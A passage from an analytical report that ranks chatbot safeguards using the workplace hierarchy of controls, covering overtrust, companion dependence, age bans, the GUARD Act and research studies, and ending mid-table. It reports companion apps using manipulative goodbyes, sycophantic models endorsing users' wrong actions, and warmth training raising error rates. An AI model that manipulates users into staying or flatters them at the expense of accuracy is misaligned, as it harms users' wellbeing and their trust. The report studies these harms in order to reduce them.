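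Prolonged use is the easiest candidate hazard to measure, but it is better understood as exposure to a hazard. Guide 51 has a separate term, "hazardous situation", for circumstances in which people are exposed to a hazard, and a four-hour session with a manipulative chatbot is one example. Long use is also a poor sign of dependence. The rating guidelines in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, distinguish dependence from frequent or extensive use. The signs they list instead include statements such as "I can't function without you", quick returns to the chatbot, and distress when it is unavailable.

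As an exception, prolonged use is the right hazard to name when the harm is lost sleep or missed schoolwork, because the hours themselves cause it. Both harms appear in research that Nguyen and colleagues review. For emotional dependence, traits are the better default. Someone who spends 40 minutes a day with a chatbot may still rely on it as their only source of comfort, and shortening other users' long sessions would not help that person.

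A company can cheat by choosing a hazard that suits its safeguard. For example, it could name "sessions over two hours" as the hazard, install a two-hour lock and announce that it had eliminated the hazard. Anyone assigning a safeguard to a level should therefore write down the hazard before looking at the safeguard. People judging a company's claim should classify the safeguard again, using a hazard they chose themselves.

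### Step 2: ask who must act, and how often

In workplaces, controls tended to work better when nobody had to decide to use them, so the next step is to list everyone who must still do something for the safeguard to work after the company has installed it.

- If nobody has to act, the safeguard belongs in the top three levels. It is elimination if the hazard is gone, substitution if something safer has replaced its source, and an engineering control if the hazard is still there but the safeguard blocks or reduces contact with it.
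- If the safeguard works by instructing, reminding or teaching people, it is an administrative control.
- If users must supply the protection themselves each time, by checking an answer or making themselves stop, it is the chatbot equivalent of personal protective equipment.

The line between the last two levels, administrative controls and protective equipment, is blurred, since a reminder to check an answer belongs to the first and the check itself to the second. This matters little, because the workplace evidence shows hardly any difference between them.

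How often people must act matters as much as whether they must act at all. Suppose a conscientious mother gets 50 health answers a year and checks 95% of them, missing the rest at random. Her chance of checking all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Most lapses do no harm because most answers are right. If 5% are wrong and her checks always catch the error, she will accept on average 50 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.125 wrong answers a year, or one every eight years. She might reasonably accept that risk, but a million parents like her would accept 125,000 wrong answers a year.

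The companion chatbot users who most need a safeguard are probably less likely than others to comply with it, so the average compliance rate across all users is likely to overstate how well it works for them.

An optional feature that hides doubtful answers is an engineering control only for people who have switched it on, and it doesn't protect anyone else. If it prevents 80% of the errors that its users would otherwise accept, but only 5% of users find it and switch it on, it prevents 4% of such errors overall, assuming those users are typical. Switching it on by default could raise that figure a great deal without changing the feature. A parental lock falls between an optional setting and a default one, because a parent must act once but the child then needs to do nothing.

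A safeguard's level also depends on what it requires of people other than the user. If software flags a worrying conversation for a moderator, the user may not have to do anything, but the safeguard fails whenever the moderator is overloaded or asleep. It still has an advantage over a warning because the moderator isn't the person who trusts the chatbot too much or is attached to it.

### Step 3: check how well it is built

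CDC lists five characteristics of the most effective engineering controls. They describe good engineering controls but don't define the category, so a safeguard can lack one and still be an engineering control. The exception is the need for minimal user action, because a safeguard that depends on continual effort from users belongs to a lower level. For chatbots, the five characteristics lead to the following questions.

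1. **Is it part of the original design?** This matters less for software than for a factory press, since a company can update an app for everyone overnight. The useful distinction is between a feature that every user receives and an add-on that some people install.
2. **Does it act at the source, before the hazard reaches anyone?** A system that corrects a dose before the parent sees it passes. One that sends a correction ten minutes later fails.
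3. **Does it prevent users from altering it?** Users can reword a request, open a second account or move to another app. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of commercial models. Most parents asking about syrup have no wish to attack anything, so tampering is a bigger problem for limits that users resent.
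4. **Does it need minimal user action?** Step 2 has already answered this.
5. **Does it leave the task undisturbed?** Some chatbot safeguards fail on purpose. A compulsory check against the label works by slowing the parent down, and a session limit interrupts the very thing the user came for. Failing here is a warning that people may look for a way round the safeguard.

Energy-based safety, which treats controls as barriers to physical energy, has a stricter test. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) applies it to hazards above 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an adult falling two metres. Such hazards call for a "direct control", which must target the hazard, bring it below that threshold when properly installed and used, and still work when someone makes an unintentional mistake during the job.

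Signs, training and alertness don't count as direct controls because they depend on people not making mistakes. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell argue that, given enough time, every worker will make one. They ask only whether each serious hazard has a direct control, and don't use levels. At a site where a crew was lifting a shelter over a pipe, five of nine serious hazards had one, for a score of 56%. A control's level in the hierarchy doesn't decide whether it passes, since even some specialised protective equipment, such as a properly anchored fall-arrest harness, can count.

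The condition about mistakes is the useful one for overtrust. A warning fails it because the father with the syrup makes his mistake by not checking, and the warning protects him only if he checks. A system that gives no dose until it has read the strength from a photo of the label could pass if it reads labels reliably.

The test works less well for emotional attachment. It covers unintentional mistakes, but someone who opens a second account to keep talking does so deliberately. CDC's question about tampering, unlike this test, covers whether a control can withstand people who want to defeat it. There is also no equivalent of the 1,500-joule threshold to show when a conversation has become dangerous enough to require a direct control.

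Raheemy and colleagues find that descriptions of good controls also repeatedly mention that somebody can verify the control is present and working. An outsider can test a two-hour lock in an afternoon with a phone. A trained behaviour, such as a tendency to discourage dependence, is much harder to verify because it may appear in one conversation and not in the next.

Initial site tests by the Construction Safety Research Alliance's *High Energy* project found that direct controls were often infeasible even in common work. For such cases, the Alliance's guidance sheet lists "alternative controls" in three categories (physical obstacles, dedicated monitoring and visual reminders), and the Alliance asks for at least two controls from different categories. By that rule, a chatbot company that had only a pop-up would need to add a safeguard from another category, such as a person who watches for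 signs of trouble.

### A two-hour limit in three forms

Suppose a student talks to a companion chatbot for three and a half hours on 200 evenings a year, and has begun to drop her friends for it. The hazard is that the chatbot acts as if it needs her, telling her that it is lonely when she leaves. The company is considering a limit of two hours a day, which could be a line in the terms of use, a pop-up that she can dismiss, or a hard stop that closes the chat until the next day.

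| Question | Line in the terms | Dismissible pop-up | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act at two hours? | The student, who must also keep track of time | The student | Nobody |
| Decisions to stop, per year | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Part of the product's design? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acts at the source? | No | No | No |
| Safe from alteration by the user? | No | No | Partly |
| Needs minimal user action? | No | No | Yes |
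| Leaves the task undisturbed? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Works if she loses track of time? | No | No | Yes |
| Level | Administrative | Administrative | Engineering |

The line in the terms of use is the weakest version. The student has probably never read it, and nothing happens if she breaks it. Under Guide 51, designers must also allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier didn't intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. It is highly predictable that a lonely user will keep talking past a limit in the small print, so designers shouldn't rely on the line. If the company suspended users who broke the rule, the line would still be an administrative control but might work much better, as the rule requiring safety glasses did when workers faced dismissal for breaking it.

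The pop-up is a real improvement because it keeps time for her, but she must still decide to stop. Some versions of the hierarchy would put the pop-up and the line in the terms on different levels. WorkSafe Saskatchewan (2026) uses six levels for both physical and psychological hazards, and places "systems that increase awareness" between engineering and administrative controls. The pop-up would go there, one level above the line in the terms. That seems to reflect the difference between them fairly, although both remain below the controls that work without her cooperation.

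The following figures are invented but plausible. If she obeys the pop-up on 30% of evenings, her average use falls from 3.5 hours to 3.05, a reduction of 13%. The hard stop cuts it to 2 hours, a reduction of 43%, if she doesn't make up the time elsewhere. If she spends the remaining hour and a half with a rival companion on half of the evenings, her total use falls by only 21%, although the company's records would still show a 43% reduction.

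A hard stop after two hours is an engineering control because it cuts off contact with the hazard without removing it. During those two hours, the chatbot still tells the user how lonely it will be without her. Removing those messages would rank higher, as elimination, and would also help users who never reach the limit. The stop could also create a new danger, for example by closing the chat while someone is describing suicidal thoughts. Guide 51 tells standards writers to avoid measures that reduce one risk by creating another intolerable one, so a hard stop would need an exception for emergencies or a handover to a person.

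Small design changes can move a time limit from one level to another. Suppose the chat closes after two hours unless the student types a request to continue. The limit changes from a reminder to a weak engineering control, because it now protects her if she does nothing and takes effort to defeat.

A hard stop on chatbot use would also count as an engineering control against overtrust, even though limiting use does very little to reduce overtrust. A safeguard's level indicates how dependably it does what it was designed to do, so someone still has to check that it was designed for the right problem.

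### Earlier attempts to rank AI safeguards

Earlier safety rankings for AI usually sort safeguards by who builds them or where they sit in the system. Sadowski's *You vs. the Robot Factory* (2025) comes closest to covering the two harms discussed here. He describes over-trust as a worker's failure to stop or override a bad recommendation, and under-trust as ignoring a good one. He also lists emotional attachment to robots and chatbots, whether or not designers intended it, as a source of hazards. In his view, software has no physical substance, so it can change the risk from a forklift or a chemical but can't create a new physical hazard by itself. He thinks it can, however, create psychological hazards directly. By this distinction, a chatbot involved in a syrup overdose changes the risk from an existing physical hazard, while emotional dependence is a psychological hazard the chatbot can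 create itself.

Sadowski divides controls into work design, which an employer can carry out, and software design, which only the developer can. For a self-driving forklift, work design includes training the staff around it, and software design includes choosing training data that match the site and giving understandable explanations. He prefers changes at the design stage to later fixes. He also reminds employers to consider elimination where the AI isn't needed, since a door with a switch may protect people from a dangerous machine better than a camera that tries to recognise them.

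Sadowski's division helps in deciding whom to contact, but it doesn't show how dependable a safeguard is. An explanation of an answer is a software-design control, but it protects only people who read it and judge it well, so step 2 would put it near the bottom of the hierarchy. Blocking a chatbot on a company network is a work-design control, and it protects staff on that network without any effort from them. Parents at home have no employer to put such controls in place. Sadowski based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with specialists, and he presents it as a starting point. CDC's *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* repeats the framework and also presents it as a starting point.

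Ziosi and colleagues start from Guide 51, which has three steps instead of five levels. Designers should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. The reasoning is much like NIOSH's, in that safety built into the product is likely to last, while guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Guide 51 has no separate step for substitution because "inherently safe design" covers both removing hazards and reducing risks through design changes.

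The closest AI equivalents, in the order that Ziosi and colleagues give them, are these.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data | Filtering what a model learns from |
| Model | Further training; removing harmful knowledge |
| System | Monitoring; filters on what goes in and comes out |
| Ecosystem | Documentation; reports of serious incidents |

This order runs from the inside of the technology outwards, regardless of how much users must do. The dismissible pop-up and the hard stop would presumably both be system-level measures, although the pop-up needs 200 decisions a year from the student and the hard stop needs none. Monitoring is also at the system level, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that it mainly detects problems and passes them on. By the test of who must act, a monitor belongs to the same level as the response it triggers. It is part of an engineering control if it closes the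 chat automatically, and part of an administrative control if it displays a helpline number.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that anyone can rank AI safeguards by expected effectiveness in advance. Filtering the training data seems to belong at the top of their hierarchy, as inherently safe design, but early evidence suggests that it can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model more reliably than simple tendencies such as toxicity. Simulated affection is also a tendency, so safeguards at the top level may not work well against it. Methods meant to remove knowledge after training tend only to hide it, and determined users can recover it.

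Other work on AI risk makes fewer distinctions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on how developers can argue that an advanced system is safe, puts eliminating hazards first and reducing the likelihood or severity of harm second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists its examples of ways to reduce risk alphabetically. This caution is understandable because the evidence is so new, but a company can't use an alphabetical list to choose between a pop-up and a lock.

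The doubts that Ziosi and colleagues raise also apply to the three steps above. A safeguard that needs no action from users can still be unreliable, and step 3 will catch only some of the ways it can fail. In particular, Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often use short interactions to test controls on a model's behaviour, while some of the worst harms develop over months. Their example is a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, after several months of conversations in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

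## Removing the product, the feature or the user's access

Elimination, the top level of the hierarchy, could mean four different measures for chatbots. A clinic can decide not to use a chatbot for a task. A company can close a companion app or remove one harmful feature from it. A company or a government can bar a group of people, usually minors, from using a chatbot, which leaves the hazard in place for everyone else.

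| Measure | Example | Level | How harm can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using a chatbot for a task | A clinic takes doses from a printed chart | Elimination, for that task | People get wrong answers elsewhere |
| Withdrawing a companion product | The closure of Soulmate | Elimination, for that product | Users move to a rival |
| Removing a harmful feature | No more guilt-tripping when users say goodbye | Elimination, if the feature is really gone | Other features encourage dependence |
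| Barring a group | No companion chatbots for under-18s | Administrative or engineering control | Minors pass as adults or use another app |

### Leaving the chatbot out of a task

A clinic eliminates the risk of wrong chatbot answers about children's doses if staff take the doses from a printed chart and have no access to a chatbot. Only telling staff not to use a chatbot is an administrative control, because a tired nurse could still ask one on a phone.

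A developer can do much the same for parents by making a chatbot decline to give doses. But the father with the syrup still needs a dose, so the benefit depends on where he looks next. In the earlier example, parents who asked 1,000 questions about doses accepted 30 wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot declines all 1,000, and 700 of the parents ask a pharmacist or read the label, which leads to a wrong dose 1% of the time. The other 300 search a forum where 10% of the answers are wrong, and accept 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 7 + 18 = 25 wrong doses, only slightly fewer than the original 30. If all 1,000 had gone to the pharmacist or the label, there would have been only 10 wrong doses.

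These figures are invented, but for any task, elimination removes one source of error and people replace it with another that may be better or worse. A chatbot that declines to give a dose should therefore direct the parent to the label and a pharmacist's phone number.

### Removing manipulative goodbyes

For emotional overreliance, the clearest feature to remove is the way some companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o pose as a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. They collected 200 goodbye replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

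Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would miss something, while others pleaded or described physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation. None of its replies were manipulative, so a companion chatbot can evidently do without such replies.

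In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of them, so they see these replies less often than one would expect from the percentages. But goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so heavy users are the most exposed.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the averages for what they did next.

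| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

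All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest effect at 14 times, but the averages imply about 16 times as many messages and six times as much time spent. The hint kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after the other replies. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 75% of 250 conversations in which someone wrote again after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it works without an established relationship.

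The experiments measured minutes in a single paid session, so they can't show that manipulative goodbyes make anyone dependent. But trouble ending a conversation makes use compulsive, and these replies cause a mild form of that trouble in people who have just started using the chatbot. Users would also lose very little if the replies were removed. In the second experiment, people who received the hint expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who received a neutral farewell.

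Companies might not remove the most effective reply, the hint, on their own. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of the six replies. The reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm raised their intention to stop using such an app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, while the hint made no significant difference. A company that responds to complaints would therefore drop the replies that sound worst but keep the hint, which holds people longest.

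Whether removal counts as elimination depends on where the manipulative replies come from. If a company wrote them into its instructions to the model, it can delete those instructions. If the model learned them in training, further training may only make them rarer. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. For someone who says goodbye every night, that could still mean five manipulative replies a year. That rate would be far below PolyBuzz's, but an auditor should report it as a low rate and not as proof that the feature is gone.

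### Removing something users value

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 hurt users far more. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play for adults worldwide without warning, and companions that had responded to flirting now changed the subject.

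De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the app update, negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. The total number of posts that mentioned mental health problems was 4 before the update and 63 after it, a rise from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. On 24 March the company offered the old version back to everyone who had signed up before February.

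The fivefold rise started from four posts, and upset users were presumably more likely to post than contented ones, so the data can't show how many Replika users suffered, or how badly. Still, the reaction seems to have been more than ordinary grumbling about an update. The share of negative posts rose much more than it had in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update that June. When the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad, 40 linked the sadness to the complete loss of the user's Replika.

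The same researchers then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and now rejected them scored 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, while those who read that nothing had changed scored 8. When the company in the story let users return to the old companion, the score for the cold version fell to 39, so most of the distress remained.

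When a company shuts down, it can't offer users an earlier version of its chatbot. The companion chatbot Soulmate closed in September 2023, and users described grief and sleeplessness.

The distress people feel when they lose a companion chatbot could be a sign of dependence as easily as evidence that the chatbot was good for them. People who quit smoking also go through weeks of distress, even though smoking was bad for them. The distress of withdrawal is a real harm, although for many people it may be temporary. Losing a useful source of support is a separate harm, and it could last much longer.

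There is some evidence that the support is real. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and other studies in which Replika users reported better well-being. In their own survey, 101 people from Replika forums felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. These enthusiasts aren't typical, but they have the most to lose from a ban. The therapist quoted in the title of TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* makes a similar point. A shutdown may deprive the widower who talks to a chatbot most evenings of a comfort that was doing him no harm.

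### Recent withdrawals, and where users go

Several large companies have since withdrawn companions from some or all of their users. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Under-18s could still use characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

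In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. The suspension would apply to accounts with a teenager's birthday and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers.

In China, the chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their "AI agent features" around the time new rules on companion services took effect in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). TechRadar reports that the platforms of the chatbots' owners, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, let people create their own companions. Xinhua doesn't say whether the rules caused the suspensions or what happened to the users.

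We can't tell from these announcements, or from a company's own records, whether people stopped using companions or switched to another service. After the Replika update, some users tried to get back what they had lost by posting ways round the new filter. Others were ready to stop paying, and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. The most useful evidence would come from asking the same teenagers about all their companion use before and after a ban.

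When one company withdraws a companion chatbot, it removes the hazard from its own product, but users can still download another company's companion. Withdrawal by three big platforms at once should work better, since users would have fewer obvious alternatives.

### Whether barring minors is elimination

Banning minors from companion chatbots looks much more like an administrative control than elimination. CDC lists limiting access to dangerous areas and machinery as an administrative control, and under a ban the companion still exists, so a 15-year-old who gets past the age check meets the same hazard. A perfect ban would count as elimination for minors, because it would leave them with no exposure, even though adults could still use the companion.

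Where a ban on children ranks depends largely on its age check. A box asking for a date of birth protects only children who answer honestly, so it belongs with the administrative controls. A check that keeps the chat closed until users prove their age is more like an interlock, a device that stops a machine from running while its guard is open. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a workplace guide based on NIOSH's hierarchy, lists interlocks as engineering controls. A ban with a strong age check therefore belongs at that level. Calling it elimination would imply that the check can't fail.

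The arithmetic is the same as for earmuffs that come off for part of the day. If barred minors either stop or carry on as much as before, the share of their companion use that remains is

remaining share = m + (1 − m) × s

where m is the share of use that the age check misses, and s is the share of blocked use that moves to another companion. Suppose that a check misses 20% and that half of the blocked use moves elsewhere. The remaining share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the ban cuts use by 40%. A perfect check would raise the cut only to 50%. Keeping the imperfect check but halving the amount of switching would raise it to 60%. If the check were just a date of birth and missed 80%, the cut would be 10%.

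These numbers are invented too, but they suggest that a ban's coverage can matter more than the last few points of accuracy in its age checks. A law can achieve wider coverage than a single company because it can bind all the rivals at once.

### The GUARD Act

The most prominent US proposal is the Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, which would ban minors from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026, as Senator Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported the vote as 22–0. The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 11 May. The bill must still pass both the Senate and the House to reach the president.

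Despite the unanimous vote, Congress may not agree on how to protect children from chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four other proposals on children's online safety that a Senate committee advanced. They conflict with a package that the House has passed and several senators consider too weak.

Under the amended GUARD Act, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. Users could unfreeze their accounts only by proving that they were adults. A date of birth alone wouldn't be enough, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically. A company could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation. This puts the work on the company, as the hierarchy recommends, although adults would also have to prove their age.

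The bill's reach depends on how it defines a companion. A chatbot qualifies if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets one of two further conditions. The first is that it persistently expresses affection or responds to the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. On a broad reading, the definition could cover a homework assistant that comforts an upset student over several weeks.

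The definition also lets companies keep their younger users by removing a chatbot's persona, simulated affection and emotional conversation, since a chatbot without these features would fall outside the ban. That would probably be better for minors who mostly want help with subjects like calculus.

Companies also have a commercial reason to seek narrow definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state laws so that some of their key products are exempt. If an exempt chatbot can still act as a friend, teenagers barred from other chatbots can switch to it, which raises s in the formula.

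### The case for and against a ban

*Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a set of letters in Issues in Science and Technology responding to an article on teenagers and chatbots, contains arguments on both sides. The founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues that companies profit from dependence, so the harms aren't faults that they will gradually fix. On this view, little short of prohibition would reliably protect minors. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argues in another letter that companion chatbots are unsafe for anyone under 18.

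The farewell study supports the point about incentives, since the most effective manipulation was also the one users punished least. But it doesn't show that regulating features must fail. Flourish is a companion too, and a law could require other companies to match its record. The stronger argument for a ban is that manipulative goodbyes are only one of many features that might cause dependence. Researchers may need years to identify the rest, and children would be using the products meanwhile.

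Law professor Jonathan Zittrain and a colleague at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reply that blocking access also does harm, because teenagers lose the benefits of chatbots and attention shifts from improving chatbots to keeping some people away from them. Replika's history slightly supports the second worry. The Italian complaint was about minors, but adults lost a feature that many valued, and the company later restored it without making the companion any safer for children.

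Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also opposes blanket bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose argues that many bills copy age checks and bans that have already failed to protect children on social media, and favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms instead. But parents must turn on parental controls, and a lonely teenager whose parents pay little attention may be both the most likely to become dependent and the least likely to get that protection.

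Age is also a crude guide to who needs protecting. According to one of the letters, people with dementia may be unable to understand that a companion is artificial, and a ban on use by minors would not help them. Removing companions from care homes may also deprive people with dementia of a benefit. Studies of PARO, a robotic seal for nursing homes, found that it eased their anxiety and depression.

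Zittrain and his colleague propose a narrower restriction. A minor would choose a role for the chatbot at the start of each conversation, such as tutor or companion, and the role would stay locked until the end. Providers could then disable the companion role below a certain age. Meta did roughly this when it withdrew its characters but kept its assistant. The proposal still requires an age check, and it fails if the tutor gradually becomes a friend over a long conversation. But it would remove far less of what teenagers value than a ban on chatbots would.

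For minors, a ban on the companion role seems defensible if it covers every major product and has a real age check. Most of the evidence on the harm of withdrawing a companion comes from adults, whose mean ages ranged from 31 to 52 across De Freitas and colleagues' surveys of Replika users, so it is weak evidence of how a 14-year-old would cope. For adults, the case for a ban is weak. They can reasonably decide that the comfort is worth the risk, and stopping chatbots from manipulating users who say goodbye would address a known problem without taking their companion away.

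### Withdrawing a companion gradually

A company that withdraws a companion can avoid some of the distress. Replika's users lost a feature overnight and didn't know why, or for how long. Announcing the date and the reason takes almost no effort. Closing the product to new users at once takes nothing away from existing users, and it stops anyone else from becoming attached to a companion that is about to disappear. The company could also let users download their conversations and, before the product closes, put those who rely on the companion in a crisis in touch with a person.

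Gradually cutting the daily time limit, as Character.AI planned to do over four weeks, gives users time to find company elsewhere. It also prolongs their exposure to the hazard, so from the first day the company should stop the chatbot from manipulating users who try to leave. Otherwise, a 15-year-old could face a month of pleas to stay. If a chatbot is encouraging someone to harm themselves, the company should close the chat and bring in human help immediately.

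The GUARD Act's 180 days would leave enough time for a gradual withdrawal, but the bill doesn't require one. A company could do nothing for six months and then freeze every account overnight. Gradual withdrawal would probably be kinder, but this is partly a guess, because De Freitas and colleagues compared a sudden change only with no change and with a change users could reverse, not with a gradual one.

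## Replacing the model's behaviour with safer behaviour

A company that doesn't want to withdraw a chatbot can change how it behaves instead. This is like the print shop's switch to plant-based inks, because people can still have the conversation, but with something less likely to hurt them. They lose less than they would if the chatbot were withdrawn, and one update can reach everybody. But the company has to find out which behaviours cause harm and check that the new behaviour doesn't cause new harms.

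### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users, and followed those users for a month. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. The dose is the number by which the vector is multiplied. At +1, the chatbot joked, described feelings and personal experiences, and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. At 0, it was Meta's unmodified Llama-3.1-70B.

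Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses. Participants talked with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal and emotional matters or UK policy. The table compares people given a relationship-seeking version (a dose above 0) with people given a relationship-avoiding one (below 0).

| Outcome, on a 0–100 scale | Difference in points |
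|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on it for advice and problems | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

These differences are modest, but attachment persisted even as enjoyment faded. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

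After four weeks, the two groups did not differ measurably in emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Removing relationship-seeking would therefore take away some enjoyment but, based on this trial, no lasting benefit.

Kirk and colleagues also counted the people who grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a signal of dependency. About 23% of participants showed it. The researchers would expect one more person to show it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional topics. This pattern in people's ratings is not a diagnosis, and ten minutes a day is far from compulsive use.

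Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because such open displays of emotion from a machine put people off. Similarly, *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of how people rate companion-like behaviour, found that US participants liked and trusted a chatbot less when it made claims about its relationship with the user.

The effect of making a chatbot less relationship-seeking therefore depends on where it starts. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, and that models had been growing more relationship-seeking each year. Reducing such a model to 0 should weaken attachment. But reducing an extreme companion from +1 to +0.5 could strengthen attachment, even though the company could truthfully advertise the product as less intense.

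The coldest version (−1) isn't the safest either. Participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to this version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A roughly neutral manner therefore looks like a better target than a cold one.

The trial also tested a safeguard that stopped the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations, but it made almost no difference to attachment. Users still found relationship-seeking versions without a memory more personal, so a chatbot's manner may affect attachment more than its memory does.

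Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than today's leading models, and the participants were adults from the general population who had agreed to join a study. A lonely teenager who sought out a companion might react more strongly. But the trial was randomised, lasted a month and measured users instead of transcripts, a combination few other tests of chatbot safeguards have.

### Sycophancy

A chatbot can also encourage dependence through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

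In the experiment closest to everyday use, 800 US adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. People who got the sycophantic version were about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their chance of using it again 13% higher.

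The experiment compared approval with disapproval, so it probably overstates what a company would gain by making a model slightly less eager to agree. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them for approval. A model that stops flattering people therefore has to tell some of them that they are wrong, and those people will like the model less. A company that trains its models on users' ratings has a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

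Changing the chatbot's tone won't fix this. In another of the experiments, 804 people read replies that were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict, but the side the reply took made a large difference. So relationship-seeking and sycophancy need separate fixes, since a chatbot can stop telling a user that it missed her and still agree with everything she says.

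### Warmth and wrong answers

Training chatbots to be friendly bears on both overtrust and attachment. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, using real conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's replies in a friendlier style while trying to keep the content the same. They then asked the original and warm versions the same factual questions.

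The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The table gives the extra errors that the warm versions made.

| What the user's message contained | Extra wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
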